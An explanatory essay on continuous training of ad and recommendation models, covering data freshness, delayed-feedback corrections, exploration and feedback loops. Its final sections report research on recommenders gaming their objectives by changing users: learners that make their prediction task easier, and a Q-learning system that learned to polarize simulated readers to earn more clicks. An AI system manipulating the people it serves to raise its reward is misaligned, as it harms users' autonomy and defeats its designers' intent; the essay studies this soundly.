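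### Fresher data or more data?

In *A Unified Batch Online Learning Framework for Click Prediction*, Iyer, Acharya and colleagues (2018) studied a click model for Microsoft's Bing search ads over periods of up to three months. The model's decision trees turn the raw inputs into features, and logistic regression turns the features into a click probability. *Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* reported in 2014 that such a combination beat either method alone by over 3%. Microsoft's engineers kept the trees fixed and updated only the logistic regression, once a day, on about two million examples.

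The updated model's AUC was only about 0.1% higher than an unchanged model's, though Iyer and colleagues consider this a significant gain for their system. They also measured relative information gain, which compares a model's logistic loss with the loss from predicting the average click rate for every ad. By this measure, the updated model was about 0.5% better in the middle of the three months and close to 1.5% better toward the end.

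Unlike AUC, relative information gain also gets worse when a model predicts too many clicks for every ad, as a stale model might after a holiday. A small change in AUC therefore isn't enough to conclude that a stale ad model is harmless. But the two percentages are on different scales, so comparing them doesn't prove that Bing's stale model suffered mainly from this kind of error.

Iyer and colleagues also stopped the daily updates on different dates and compared the resulting versions over the same later period. Older versions did only slightly worse. One version, last updated on March 5, kept most of its advantage over the original fixed model after more than two months without updates. It also beat a model trained from scratch on the first week of April, though it had been trained on several months of data rather than a single week.

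Comparing a frozen model with a continuously trained one therefore mixes two benefits, because the continuously trained one has both newer data and more of it. The Criteo simulation has the same problem, since by the end the updated model has trained on almost seven days of data and the batch model on five. Comparing the five-hour and half-hour intervals is fairer because both models train on nearly the same examples. Their difference, 0.14 on the 100-point scale, is a better estimate of the benefit of freshness alone, and it's less than half of the total gain.

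Microsoft's results also show that a model can fit recent data too closely. Iyer and colleagues got the best predictions from 5 or 10 passes over each day's examples. With 50 or more, the model did worse on the next day. They also compared the gradually updated model with one retrained from scratch every day on the previous week's data. The updated model did better on several days, and the retrained model's accuracy dropped sharply twice when the traffic changed. Updating every four hours instead of every day made little difference.

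### A few hours at Meta

A delay of a few hours mattered much more at Meta. *QuickUpdate* (Matam, Ramezani and colleagues, 2024) tested one of the company's largest ad models, which was first trained on several weeks of data. A few more hours of data add little to several weeks, so the comparison comes closer to isolating freshness. A serving model seven hours out of date had a loss more than 0.6% higher than a fully fresh one, measured by normalized entropy (the logistic loss divided by a constant). When the engineers design ways to shrink updates, they allow the loss to rise by no more than 0.01%, so the increase from a seven-hour delay was over 60 times their limit.

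Most of this benefit came from a small part of the model. Although 58% of the model changed in ten minutes of training, Matam and colleagues stayed within the 0.01% limit for six hours by sending all the dense parameters but only 5% of the embedding rows every ten minutes. They chose the rows whose record of past gradients had changed most since the last update. Over the six hours, these updates covered 7.3% of all rows. A high rate of change in the embeddings, like the one Yu and colleagues measured at ByteDance, is therefore a poor predictor of how much accuracy a service would lose by delaying updates.

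Bing's model could go without updates for two months, while Meta's lost accuracy in hours. One plausible reason is that the two models store different kinds of information in their weights. Bing's inputs include past click rates for features of the ad, the query and the user. A weight that sets how much an ad's past click rate affects the prediction can stay useful for months. Meta's model stores information about individual users and items in embeddings, which need training whenever a new user or item arrives. Neither paper tests this explanation, and the companies also differ in traffic, metrics and model size.

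There is less evidence about intervals shorter than ten minutes. Yu and colleagues built LiveUpdate, which trains small corrections to the embeddings directly on the serving machines. At ByteDance, these machines' CPUs were never more than about 20% busy, so they had room for training, and the corrections don't have to cross the network. On recorded data, LiveUpdate was 0.04 to 0.24% more accurate than systems that send partial updates from a separate training cluster. Some of those systems also leave out many of the changed weights, so faster updates may not account for all of the difference. *Ekko*, a paper by Sima, Fu and colleagues about a recommender system developed with Tencent, also argues that delays of dozens of minutes harm the service.

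Meta's *Model Freshness Systems at Scale* (2025) describes how engineers went further than in QuickUpdate, cutting the delay between training and serving from 3–6 hours in 2021–2022 to about a minute. The paper states that fresher models can significantly improve user engagement, but gives no figures. It also reports that some models do well with hourly updates while others need them within minutes. Even within one ranking model, item embeddings can gain from immediate updates, while the dense parameters can be updated tens of minutes later.

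Companies produced almost all of this evidence by testing systems they had built and wanted to justify. They usually report relative changes without the underlying values, and most of the data is private. Criteo's dataset is public, and Iyer and colleagues released theirs, but an outsider can't rerun the tests at Meta or the live test at ByteDance. A team that tried frequent updates and found daily retraining good enough would have less reason to write a paper, so the published gains are probably larger than typical ones. Recorded data can show that a fresher model would have predicted past clicks better, but not how users would have reacted to the different items that model would have chosen.

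### Fresh inputs instead of fresh weights

A prediction depends on both the inputs and the weights, so a service can try to keep up with its users by refreshing either. LinkedIn refreshed the inputs. The newsletter Machine Learning at Scale explains that members' recent actions used to affect recommendations only after a delay, because LinkedIn collected them in an offline store and turned them into features in periodic batches. LinkedIn then switched to features that it updates in near real time. The newsletter reports that members dismissed 20% fewer job recommendations, sessions in which they engaged with the feed rose by 0.68%, and revenue from sponsored posts rose by 0.46%.

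These figures measure what members did, while those from Microsoft and Meta measure how well a model predicted clicks, so comparing them can't show whether fresh inputs or fresh weights help more. An experiment could answer this for a given service by dividing users into four groups, one for each combination of fresh or stale inputs and fresh or stale weights. If fresh weights helped much less when the inputs were also fresh, the benefits of the two would partly overlap.

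Fresh inputs probably provide some of the same benefit as fresh weights. If the yarn ad's click rate falls from 15% in November to 5% in June, a model that receives only the ad's identifier needs new weights to predict the new rate. If the model also receives the ad's click rate over the past day, that input falls to about 5%, and old weights that predict roughly yesterday's rate still work. Bing's use of past click rates may have helped its old models stay accurate in this way, although Iyer and colleagues don't say how often Microsoft refreshed those rates.

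A listener's recent history can do the same for a change of mood, as long as the model learned in training how to respond to that kind of history and has useful embeddings for the tracks in it.

Newly uploaded tracks don't have such embeddings yet. Inputs such as the artist or the share of early listeners who finished the track can partly make up for this, but they leave out much of what distinguishes the track from others. Inputs also can't help much when the same listening history starts to predict different tastes. If a film makes an old song popular with teenagers, a model that has learned to treat the song as a sign of an older listener will keep doing so until its weights change.

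Yandex Music refreshes both its inputs and its weights. This suggests that its engineers see some benefit in fresh weights even when the inputs are fresh, but its live test did not measure that benefit separately.

### New facts in a language model's context

For a language model, the corresponding fresh input is the text supplied in its context before it answers. Supplying text this way works well for a change such as a library function's new name, because the fact is easy to state briefly and the model can already use documentation. The change also takes effect immediately and doesn't require thousands of users to run into the old name first.

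Fresh input is a less reliable substitute for weight updates when the model has to learn from examples of behavior. In *Real-Time Personalization for LLM-based Recommendation with Customized In-Context Learning*, Bao, Yan and colleagues (2024) studied language models used as recommenders. Developers usually fine-tune such a model, or train it further on a specific task, and retraining it whenever users' interests change is expensive. Adding a user's recent choices to the context of a fine-tuned model did not work, so Bao and colleagues trained the model on inputs that already contained recent choices. It could then follow a user's changing interests without further weight updates. The method still needs one round of training for the model to learn to use the fresh input, much as a ranking model has to learn to use a listening history.

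Context also doesn't help when the software fails to supply the right text. A model that is confident in the old function name may never search for the new one. A long document also has to be processed again for each request that uses it, whereas updated weights make the new information available in every request.

Some patterns in users' reactions are also hard to put into words. A code editor's model may learn from millions of accepted and rejected suggestions that programmers want fewer interruptions at certain points in a file. A developer could write "make fewer suggestions" in the prompt, but that wouldn't specify which suggestions to drop. Cursor instead updates its model's weights using these reactions, and reports measurable gains.

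## Why is user behavior a misleading training signal?

A programmer accepts or rejects one of Cursor's suggestions within seconds, so the outcome is known almost immediately, but a shopper who clicks an ad today may not buy until next week. Until then, the shopper's record in the log looks the same as that of someone who will never buy, and training a model within minutes requires labeling the shopper as a buyer or a non-buyer. The log also doesn't show how the shopper would have reacted to ads that the service didn't display. Collecting more data of the same kind solves neither problem, and training on it sooner can make both worse.

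### Waiting for the purchase

Advertisers call a purchase, or another action they want from a user, a conversion. *Multi-Head Online Learning for Delayed Feedback Modeling* (2022) reports that 58.7% of the conversions in a public Criteo dataset came on the first day after the click, and the rest came later in a 30-day period. A company can wait 30 days for complete outcomes, but its training data will then be a month old. If it trains sooner, it treats many future buyers as non-buyers. Engineers call these examples fake negatives.

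Suppose 1,000 people click an ad and 100 of them will eventually buy. If the company waits one day and the delays match Criteo's, it records 59 buyers and 941 non-buyers, so the model learns a conversion rate of 5.9% instead of 10%. The error also varies between ads. *Handling many conversions per click in modeling delayed feedback* (Badanidiyuru Varadaraja, Evdokimov and colleagues, 2021) found that at Google the pattern of delays differs between advertisers and can change over time. A sofa seller whose customers think for a week would therefore have more of its buyers missed than a seller of phone cases, and the model would rank the sofa ads too low.

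Continuing to train on such data can be worse than stopping. In *Real Negatives Matter* (2021), Gu, Sheng and colleagues simulated continuous training on Criteo's conversion data and on data from Alibaba's ad system, training on each hour and testing on the next. They trained one model on labels that were set after a 15-minute wait for a conversion and never corrected. On the Criteo data, where only 35% of conversions come within 15 minutes, its AUC was 0.7989, compared with 0.8075 for a frozen model, which had stopped training before the test period. On Alibaba's data, where about 55% of conversions come that quickly, the uncorrected model ranked examples better than the frozen one, but its logistic loss was slightly worse.

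### Counting every example as a negative first

Clicks can also come late. At Twitter, a user might click a video ad a minute, an hour or even a day after it appeared. Ktena, Myana and colleagues (2019) write in *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* that delaying model updates by even five minutes could do serious damage, though they give no figures. Twitter therefore added every ad to the training data as a non-click as soon as it appeared, and if the user clicked later, added the same example again as a click.

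This makes clicks look rarer than they are, by an amount that is easy to calculate. Suppose the service shows N ads, each with a true click probability p. The training data receives N negatives at once and pN positives later. The share of positives, b, is therefore

b = pN / (N + pN) = p / (1 + p)

A model trained on this data learns b. Multiplying both sides by 1 + p gives b + bp = p, so b = p(1 − b), and the true probability is

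p = b / (1 − b)

With p = 0.10, 1,000 ads produce 1,000 negatives and 100 positives. The model learns b = 100/1,100, or 0.091, and the formula turns this back into 0.091/0.909 = 0.10. Since each positive has a matching negative, b can't exceed one half in the data, and the corrected probability can't exceed 1.

Twitter's engineers tested this formula and a version that makes the correction during training. The second version multiplies the loss on each positive by 1 + f and the loss on each negative by (1 − f)(1 + f), where f is the model's current prediction. At f = 0.10, these weights are 1.1 and 0.99. The 100 positives then count as 110 and the 1,000 negatives as 990, so positives make up 10% of the total and the loss doesn't push the prediction away from the correct answer.

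Ktena and colleagues compared the weighted loss with waiting before training. They trained on two days of ad data, tested on the next four hours, and measured relative cross entropy, a percentage score like Bing's relative information gain, where higher is better. The score was 8.02 with a one-hour wait, 11.21 with a nine-hour wait, and 11.47 with the weighted loss and no wait. Most of the improvement over the one-hour wait therefore comes from more accurate labels, which a company could also get by waiting longer. The weighted loss does slightly better than the nine-hour wait and lets the model train immediately.

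In a live test on 1% of traffic, with new model weights every ten minutes, the weighted loss produced 55% more revenue per thousand ad requests and a 23% higher click-through rate than the ordinary logistic loss without a wait. The formula did almost as well. The test ignored advertisers' budgets, so the revenue gain would probably be smaller in a full launch. A third method, which takes an extra training step after each click to undo the earlier false non-click, had matched the other two offline but became unstable within two days of live training.

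The formula helped even though it can't change the order in which a model ranks examples, since b/(1 − b) rises whenever b rises. Gu and colleagues measured the same AUC with and without it. But an auction also takes account of advertisers' bids, and the formula raises high predictions by a larger proportion than low ones, which can change which ad wins. For example, a learned value of 0.02 becomes 0.0204, while 0.33 becomes 0.49.

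The correction removes the effect of entering examples twice, but it doesn't account for clicks that haven't arrived yet. In effect, it divides the clicks received so far by the ads shown so far. If a new ad with a true click rate of 10% has been shown 1,000 times in the past hour and half of its clicks are still to come, it has received 50 clicks, and the corrected estimate is 5%. For an ad that has run for weeks with steady traffic, late clicks from earlier showings make up for those still missing. Long delays make the correction less reliable. Gu and colleagues found that it improved the logistic loss on Alibaba's conversions but made it worse on Criteo's.

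### From Chapelle to Alibaba

An earlier method uses the time since the click. Chapelle (2014), in *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising*, trains two models together, one for the probability f that a user will ever convert and one for how long the conversion will take. As Ktena and colleagues describe it, the second model assumes that delays follow an exponential distribution with rate λ. The probability of seeing no conversion by time e after the click is then

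1 − f + f·exp(−λe)

The first part, 1 − f, covers people who will never convert, and the second covers those who haven't converted yet. Suppose f is 0.10 and buyers take two days on average. If someone hasn't bought one day after clicking, the chance that they still will is 0.061/0.961, or 6.3%. After ten days it is below 0.1%. The training loss uses these probabilities, so a click without a purchase counts very little as a negative example at first and almost fully once enough time has passed.

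This method accounts for the delay directly, but it assumes an exponential curve that real delays may not follow. It also needs repeated snapshots of the data to keep track of how long each example has gone without a conversion. Ktena and colleagues considered these snapshots too resource-intensive for continuous training, so Twitter chose a method that ignores elapsed time.

Gu and colleagues found another flaw in Twitter's method. Users who convert enter the data twice and others only once, so a user with a 50% chance of converting enters 1.5 times on average, and a user with a 2% chance only 1.02 times. The model therefore trains too much on likely buyers. The supplement to Twitter's paper also questions a step in the original derivation and proposes slightly different weights that lead to the same final prediction.

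Alibaba's solution is to enter every example twice, including those that never convert. The first entry comes after a short wait, with whatever label is available, and the second comes later with the final label. Take 1,000 clicks that lead to 100 purchases, 55 of them within the first 15 minutes. The first round contains 55 positives and the second 100, so the model sees 155 positives among 2,000 entries, or 7.75%. In general, if d is the probability of a purchase after the short wait, then

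b = p − d/2

Here d is 0.045, which gives 0.10 − 0.0225 = 0.0775. Gu and colleagues train a separate model to estimate d and use that estimate to weight the loss so that the main model learns p.

On Alibaba's data this raised AUC to 0.6483, compared with 0.6440 for Twitter's weighted loss and 0.6537 for a hypothetical model that knows every outcome immediately. In a live test, the conversion rate was 8.5% higher than with a model that had stopped training, so the figure combines the benefits of the correction and of fresh weights. Confirming that someone hasn't bought anything means waiting until a purchase would no longer count, which takes one or seven days in Alibaba's system. The wait does little harm to freshness, because the example has already entered training once. On the Criteo data, results barely changed as long as the second entry came after at least three days.

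Another approach divides the prediction by time. For services that retrain only daily or weekly, Gu and colleagues built a model with several outputs, or heads, that predict whether a purchase will happen within one day, three days, five days or at all. Each head can train as soon as its period ends, so the one-day head can already train on yesterday's clicks. *Multi-Head Online Learning for Delayed Feedback Modeling* uses several heads in online training.

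### Ads that never get a second chance

All these methods assume that the outcome will eventually reach the log, but an ad that the service never showed has no outcome.

Suppose two new ads both have a true click-through rate of 5%, and the service shows each of them 20 times. The chance that an ad gets no clicks is 0.95^20, or 36%. Say the first ad gets none and the second gets one. A purely greedy ranker, which always shows the ad with the highest estimated click-through rate, now estimates 0% for the first ad and 5% for the second, so it shows only the second from then on. After a million more showings, it has a very accurate estimate for the second ad but still has data from only 20 showings of the first.

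The mistake lasts because the ranker corrects overestimates but not underestimates. If it overestimates an ad, it shows the ad often, collects non-clicks and lowers the estimate. If it underestimates an ad, it stops showing the ad and so stops collecting the data that could raise the estimate. An ad with a true CTR of 10%, twice its rival's, still has a 12% chance of getting no clicks in its first 20 showings.

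More frequent updates can make this worse. If a greedy ranker updates after showing an ad five times, an ad with a 5% click rate has a 77% chance of getting no clicks before the first update. Real ranking models change less abruptly because they also use data from similar ads and limit the size of each update, but they still learn only from the ads they show.

Testing a new model on the same log is unlikely to expose the error. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) points out that such tests favor models similar to the one that produced the log. A new model that would correctly put the first ad on top gets no credit, because the log contains no clicks on that ad.

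### Position, popularity and calibration

Among the items a service shows, those near the top of the list get more attention and are more likely to be clicked, an effect called position bias. Chaney and colleagues approximate it by multiplying the appeal of the item in position n by n^(−0.8). The factor is 0.57 at position 2 and 0.16 at position 10. If click rates fell in the same proportion, an ad that gets 5% at the top of the page would get 0.8% in tenth place. A model that doesn't correct for position will underestimate the ad's appeal and leave it in tenth place.

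A common remedy for position bias is to give the model the position as an input during training and then score all candidates as if they were in the same position. For this to work, the log must contain similar ads in different positions. If the best ads are always at the top, the model can't separate the effect of the ad on clicks from the effect of its position. Randomly swapping the positions of a few ads provides the missing comparison.

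Without such a correction, small early differences can grow. A video that happens to get a few likes in its first hour moves up the list, where more people see it and some of them like it too. Another video that viewers would enjoy just as much, but that has a slower first hour, stays further down and may end up with far fewer likes.

The feedback loop also affects attempts to correct a model's predictions. Google's 2013 ad system had a calibration layer, which adjusts predicted click rates to match observed ones. If ads with a predicted rate of 2% actually get clicks 3% of the time, the layer raises the prediction to about 3%. Those ads then win auctions they previously lost, including some for searches they fit less well, so their observed rate may fall and the correction changes the data it was based on. McMahan and colleagues write that this loop makes it impossible to guarantee in theory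 what calibration will do without strong additional assumptions. Google used calibration anyway, and its more flexible version clearly reduced errors at the high and low ends of the range of predictions.

### What exploration costs

The usual remedy for a greedy ranker is exploration, which means sometimes showing an item without the highest estimate to learn more about it. In Thompson sampling, the ranker keeps a range of plausible click rates for each ad, draws one at random from each range, and shows the ad with the highest draw. If every rate was equally plausible at the start, the rate drawn for the unlucky ad with no clicks in 20 showings is still above 5% about 34% of the time. After 100 showings without a click, this happens only 0.6% of the time. The upper confidence bound (UCB) method instead adds a bonus to each item's estimate that shrinks as the item is shown more.

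Both methods need to know how uncertain each estimate is, which is hard for a model with billions of weights. McMahan and colleagues found a measure that takes little computation. It uses the separate learning rates in Google's model, which are highest for weights with little history. Adding up the rates for an ad's features gives a limit on how far one more example could move the prediction. They tested this score on artificial clicks, for which they knew the true click rates, and it was higher where the prediction errors were larger. It worked about as well as training 32 models on random parts of the data and comparing them.

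McMahan and colleagues don't say how much Google lost by exploring, but a simple example gives a rough idea. Suppose a service handles a million requests a day, and users click its best ads 5% of the time and randomly chosen ads 2% of the time. Showing random ads on 1% of requests would lose 300 clicks a day out of 50,000, or 0.6%. But with 1,000 candidate ads, each would get only ten random showings a day. It would take 100 days to give each ad 1,000 showings, and by then many of the ads would have changed. Giving each of Kuaishou's 10 million daily uploads just 20 views would take 200 million views a day.

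Random choices also make the rest of the log more useful. If an item had a 1% chance of appearing and the service recorded that chance, engineers can count its outcome 100 times, the same weighting that Google applies to non-clicks. This can't work for a purely greedy ranker, because an item with no chance of appearing has no outcomes to multiply. Chaney and colleagues tried weighting methods in a preliminary experiment and found that these methods could make simulated users better off and make their behavior less uniform. They advise companies to record at least which recommender was running when each action took place.

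### Simulating the loop

Researchers can't easily observe what a real service would have done without its feedback loop, so much of the evidence comes from simulations. Chaney and colleagues simulated 100 users who each choose one item per step, based on their own fixed tastes and the item's position in the list. Before choosing, users know on average 98% of an item's value to them. The researchers compared four common types of recommender with a random one and an ideal one with access to everyone's true tastes.

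One version ran 50 steps without recommendations, trained each recommender once and ran another 50 steps. The other retrained the recommenders after every step from the tenth onward. Each user was then paired with the user rated most similar by the recommender, and the overlap between their choices was measured. With a single training, the overlap rose slightly above the level under ideal recommendations and then returned to it. With repeated training, it rose above that level for all four recommenders and kept growing, with no corresponding benefit to users. Users who benefited less from the recommendations generally had more overlap with their partner.

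The second version resembles continuous training, so the result suggests that a loop can make people's behavior more uniform without changing what they like. This effect is separate from popularity, however. Two of the recommenders produced similar overlap, but one concentrated consumption on fewer items.

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) studies the case in which tastes do change. It models one user's interest in each item as a number μ, and the user clicks with probability 1/(1 + e^(−μ)). For an item with positive reinforcement, a click raises μ by a small step and a non-click lowers it by the same amount. The chance of a click is 88% at μ = 2, so interest tends to rise further, and 12% at μ = −2, so interest tends to fall.

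Jiang and colleagues call a user's interest degenerate if its distance from the starting point eventually exceeds any limit. They prove that if the service keeps showing an item forever, this is certain to happen under mild conditions. The weaker form of degeneracy requires only some chance that interest moves up when it is high and down when it is low. Even a walk directed by coin flips meets that condition, although it keeps returning to its start. The stronger form, in which interest never returns, requires steps of limited size and a steady average push away from the middle, as in the example with positive reinforcement.

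In the simulation, the recommender chose five of 100 items at each of 5,000 steps. With every recommender except a random one, both the items shown and the user's highest interests quickly narrowed to the five items with the strongest positive reinforcement. Accuracy sped up this narrowing, which was fastest with a recommender that knew the user's interests exactly, followed by Thompson sampling and then UCB.

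Exploring a little, by adding a small amount of noise to the fully informed recommender, made interests run away faster, because the recommender found by chance items with stronger reinforcement than the ones it was already recommending. Larger amounts of noise slowed the process again. Continually adding new items worked better for UCB and Thompson sampling. Interests stopped running away under UCB even when the pool of items grew ever more slowly, but under Thompson sampling the pool had to grow at a constant rate. New items didn't prevent the runaway with the fully informed recommender.

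A click log alone might not distinguish these two simulated worlds. In both, a user's choices become narrower or more like other people's, but only in the one built by Jiang and colleagues do the user's interests change. (Whether training rewards a recommender for causing such changes is a separate question.)

Neither simulation can measure how strong these effects are in a real service, because the researchers chose the rules that produce them. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can observe interest directly and that they treat items and users as independent. *Dynamic Causal Collaborative Filtering* (2022) argues that this independence contradicts how many recommenders work, since they use one person's behavior to predict another's. The studies of real users that Jiang and colleagues review disagree. Some found echo chambers, others found evidence against them in online news, and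 one concluded that on Facebook people's own choices mattered more than the algorithm.

Simulation results can also depend on small decisions by the researchers. In *Simulation as Experiment*, Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the simulation by Chaney and colleagues, at first pairing users by their true tastes instead of by the recommender's estimates of those tastes. This changed one line among hundreds in the code. Two of the recommenders that had seemed to make users too similar now made them less similar than ideal recommendations would. Both ways of pairing users are reasonable, so anyone claiming that recommenders homogenize behavior needs to specify which users are being compared. A simulation can still show that a mechanism is possible, and Winecoff and colleagues defend simple models for that purpose.

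### Long tasks and open-ended answers

Delayed feedback is harder to correct for when the product is an agent, a language model that carries out a task in many steps. Suppose a coding agent changes 20 files, the user accepts the changes, and a serious bug appears three weeks later. The methods used at Twitter and Alibaba correct negatives that later turn out to be positives, but this case needs the opposite correction. The bug report may also come from another person using another program, with no key linking it to the original task. Even with a link, one bad outcome isn't enough to identify which of the agent's hundreds of steps caused it. Training on reactions that arrive within an hour, as Cursor does with its agent model Composer, keeps the data fresh but leaves out these late outcomes.

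The age of the data also matters more if the model learns as a policy. A ranking model can still use an old click, because the click is evidence about the user and the item whichever version of the model chose the item. But many reinforcement learning methods work best with on-policy data, which comes from the same version of the model that is being trained. A service that updates every ten minutes replaces its weights about 3,000 times in three weeks, so a three-week-old outcome comes from a much earlier version, whose choices the current version might never make.

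Selection changes too, because a language model has no fixed catalog of answers. An ad that did badly by chance remains in the database, and engineers can show it again. A user who asks a chatbot for advice usually sees one of an enormous number of possible answers, and the exact question may never come up again. Language models explore somewhat, since they usually pick their words partly at random. But if a model takes a certain approach in only one of 10,000 answers, there is about a 90% chance that it won't appear in 1,000 answers. Training that makes approved answers more likely can then make this approach even rarer, although no user has judged it.

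Deliberate exploration can also do far more harm than it does in advertising. An irrelevant ad wastes a moment of someone's attention, whereas an agent that tries an unusual way of moving a customer's database might destroy it. A developer can let the agent experiment on copies of real systems instead, but the feedback then comes from automated tests or hired graders and may not match what users would have wanted.

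## Does continuous training reward a recommender for changing its users?

A feedback loop can narrow people's choices even if training doesn't reward the recommender for it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, makes a stronger claim in his book *Human Compatible*: training can reward a recommender for changing its users. He argues that changing what people like can get more clicks than showing them what they already like. "The solution is to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable," he writes, in a passage quoted by *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, an online forum post about whether there is evidence for the claim. A service can more reliably pick items that a predictable user will click, and Russell adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable. He repeated the argument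 in his BBC Reith Lectures, where, according to Computing's *Social media*, he said that the algorithm learns to modify the user's mind to maximize its own reward.

Continuous training rewards a recommender for changing its users only if four conditions hold. Recommendations must change people, and some of those people must then click more. Training must credit the model for those later clicks, and training must also find a series of recommendations that leads to them.

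### What a next-click model gets credit for

A single update to an ordinary ranking model doesn't reward it for later clicks. In Google's 2013 ad model, for instance, each update treats the logged features and outcome as fixed. Changing a weight may alter what the service shows tomorrow, and so what tomorrow's log contains, but the update rule doesn't include that effect. If a video makes a viewer easier to predict next week, the smaller errors that result don't reinforce the choice of that video.

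Reinforcement learning can be different, because a policy can train on the sum of present and future rewards:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much weight later rewards get. At γ = 0, only the next click counts.

Suppose a reader will see ten more articles, and clicks 30% of those from a favorite source and 10% of those from a source on the other side of politics. Suppose also that three articles from the opposing source would irritate the reader into clicking 50% of the favorite source's articles from then on. A next-click model shows only the favorite source and gets 3 clicks on average. Showing three opposing articles first gets an average of 0.3 clicks from those and 3.5 from the other seven, or 3.8 in total. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the discounted total is 2.17 clicks if the opposing articles are shown first and 1.95 if only the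 favorite source is shown, so training favors irritating the reader. With γ = 0.8, the totals are 1.26 and 1.34, so training favors showing only the favorite source.

Russell's passage is about algorithms that maximize click-through. This usually means maximizing the chance of the next click, so his conclusion doesn't follow for most of the ranking models described so far. It could apply to recommenders that optimize longer-term engagement. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes these recommenders as a growing trend and cites work at YouTube and Meta.

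It is hard to tell from outside whether a service has such an incentive. Inflammatory articles may get plenty of clicks right away, so a model trained only to predict the next click could also promote them and make readers more extreme as a side effect. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) propose separating the two cases by comparing a trained policy with the one that the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on people's preferences. If the two policies recommend different things in the same situation, the real one is exploiting its influence on users. Researchers can run this comparison in a simulation, but not on the public.

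### Incentives that enter through selection

A next-click model can still end up with an incentive to change its users if something outside the model selects for the results. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, where they define auto-induced distributional shift as any change that an algorithm causes in its own future inputs. Such a shift can be welcome, as when a collision alarm prevents the crashes it predicts. It becomes a problem when a recommender can improve its accuracy by making its users easier to predict, but its designers wanted it only to get better at predicting them. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden if the learner behaves as though it weren't there, and revealed if training would lead the learner to act on it.

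They built two tiny problems, which they call unit tests, to find out when this incentive stays hidden. In one of them, a learner predicts two random numbers at every step. Both average zero, so the intended answer is zero for each. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for number A, number B will be exactly zero at the next step. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, predicting zero for both gives an average squared error of 1 + 1 = 2 per step. Always predicting just over 0.5 for A gives an error of about 1.25 for A and none for B, so the learner does better by making its task easier.

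Ordinary gradient descent almost never learned to do this, because each step only reduces the current error. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, an outer loop that trains many learners in parallel, each on its own copy of the problem. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. A learner that happened to predict above 0.5 just before now has an easier problem and a lower error, so the outer loop copies its weights. Many learners trained this way failed the test. Failures were more common with larger populations, which are more likely to contain an unusual learner, and with shorter intervals, which allow more rounds of selection.

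The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its own previous move:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. Constant cooperation therefore earns 0 per round, and constant defection earns −0.5. A learner with γ = 0 is supposed to defect, so cooperation is the sign that it has picked up an incentive to influence its own future. Population-based training again often produced cooperation.

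A Q-learning system failed this test without any outer loop. Q-learning estimates the value of each action from the rewards that followed it. In three of five runs with γ = 0, the system kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time. The payoffs in the table explain why. If the system repeats its previous move in a share q of all rounds, whichever move it is, defecting earns an average of −0.5q + 0.5(1 − q), or 0.5 − q, and cooperating earns q − 1. Cooperation looks better whenever q is above 75%, because the system attributes to its current move a reward that came from the previous one.

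This failure is relevant to continuous training because a deployed model also learns from data shaped by its own recent choices. If a month of angry videos has made viewers click more on everything, and most of what they see is still angry videos, a model could attribute the extra clicks to the anger of the current video. However, the learner in the test had no record of its previous move. A ranking model that receives the viewer's recent history has at least some chance of distinguishing the effect of earlier videos from that of the current one.

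Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner makes its environment easier, the next learner there gets the benefit, so selection no longer favors learners that do this. Context swapping reduced failures in both tests to nearly the level without an outer loop, although small populations with very short intervals still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

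The remedy didn't work in a more realistic simulation of news recommendation. There, a small neural network decided which type of article to put at the top for each type of user. Showing an article to a type of user raised their interest in similar articles, and users became more or less likely to return depending on how much the top article interested them. In 20 trials, population-based training improved accuracy sooner, but it also changed users' interests and the mix of users faster. The audience usually shrank to a single type of user within a few hundred steps.

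Krueger and colleagues built these shifts into their simulation, but the simulation does show that selection can speed them up without changing what each model trains to predict. However, compared with other models of the same accuracy, the selected models caused more change only when accuracy was above 60%, and less when it was low.

Companies also select between models through A/B tests. If a test keeps each listener on one version for a month and engineers adopt the version with more listening time, they select for everything that version did to its listeners that month, including any change in their tastes. This is true even if both versions trained only on the next click. But choosing between two versions a few times a year is much weaker selection than copying the best of 20 learners every ten steps, and Krueger and colleagues did not study A/B tests. A company could apply context swapping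 by moving its users between versions every day, but it would then also miss slow effects it wants to know about, such as people gradually tiring of the service.

How often a service updates its weights therefore matters less than which outcomes its training or selection counts. A model trained to predict the next click has no term for later effects in its objective, even if it updates every ten minutes, while a policy retrained once a month on 30 days of listening does account for them. Continuous training does speed up the feedback loop, because a user whose tastes have changed affects the model within minutes.

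### What simulated users can be made to do

Kasirzadeh and Evans tested whether a policy that counts later clicks would learn a detour like the one in the ten-article example. They trained a Q-learning system on five kinds of simulated reader. It made 30 recommendations to each reader, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The "strong left" reader, for instance, initially clicked 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. Whenever readers saw an article from the opposing side, they became more likely to click articles from their own side, up to a maximum of 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on research that found such a backlash among social media users, but they describe their version as greatly simplified.

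The system learned a three-phase strategy. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it identified which side the reader was on. For most of the second quarter, it showed articles from the opposite side. In the second half, it showed mostly articles from the reader's own side, which the reader now clicked more often. It used the same strategy on left-wing and right-wing readers, with the sides reversed, but not on centrists, because it had no way to polarize them. It also used the strategy on kinds of readers that were absent from its training.

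A much simpler recommender earned about as many clicks. It chose sources at random for the first ten articles and then stuck with whichever had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training repeatedly produced the polarizing strategy even though a simpler one did nearly as well. Polarizing these readers also added little reward, so a modest penalty might have prevented it.

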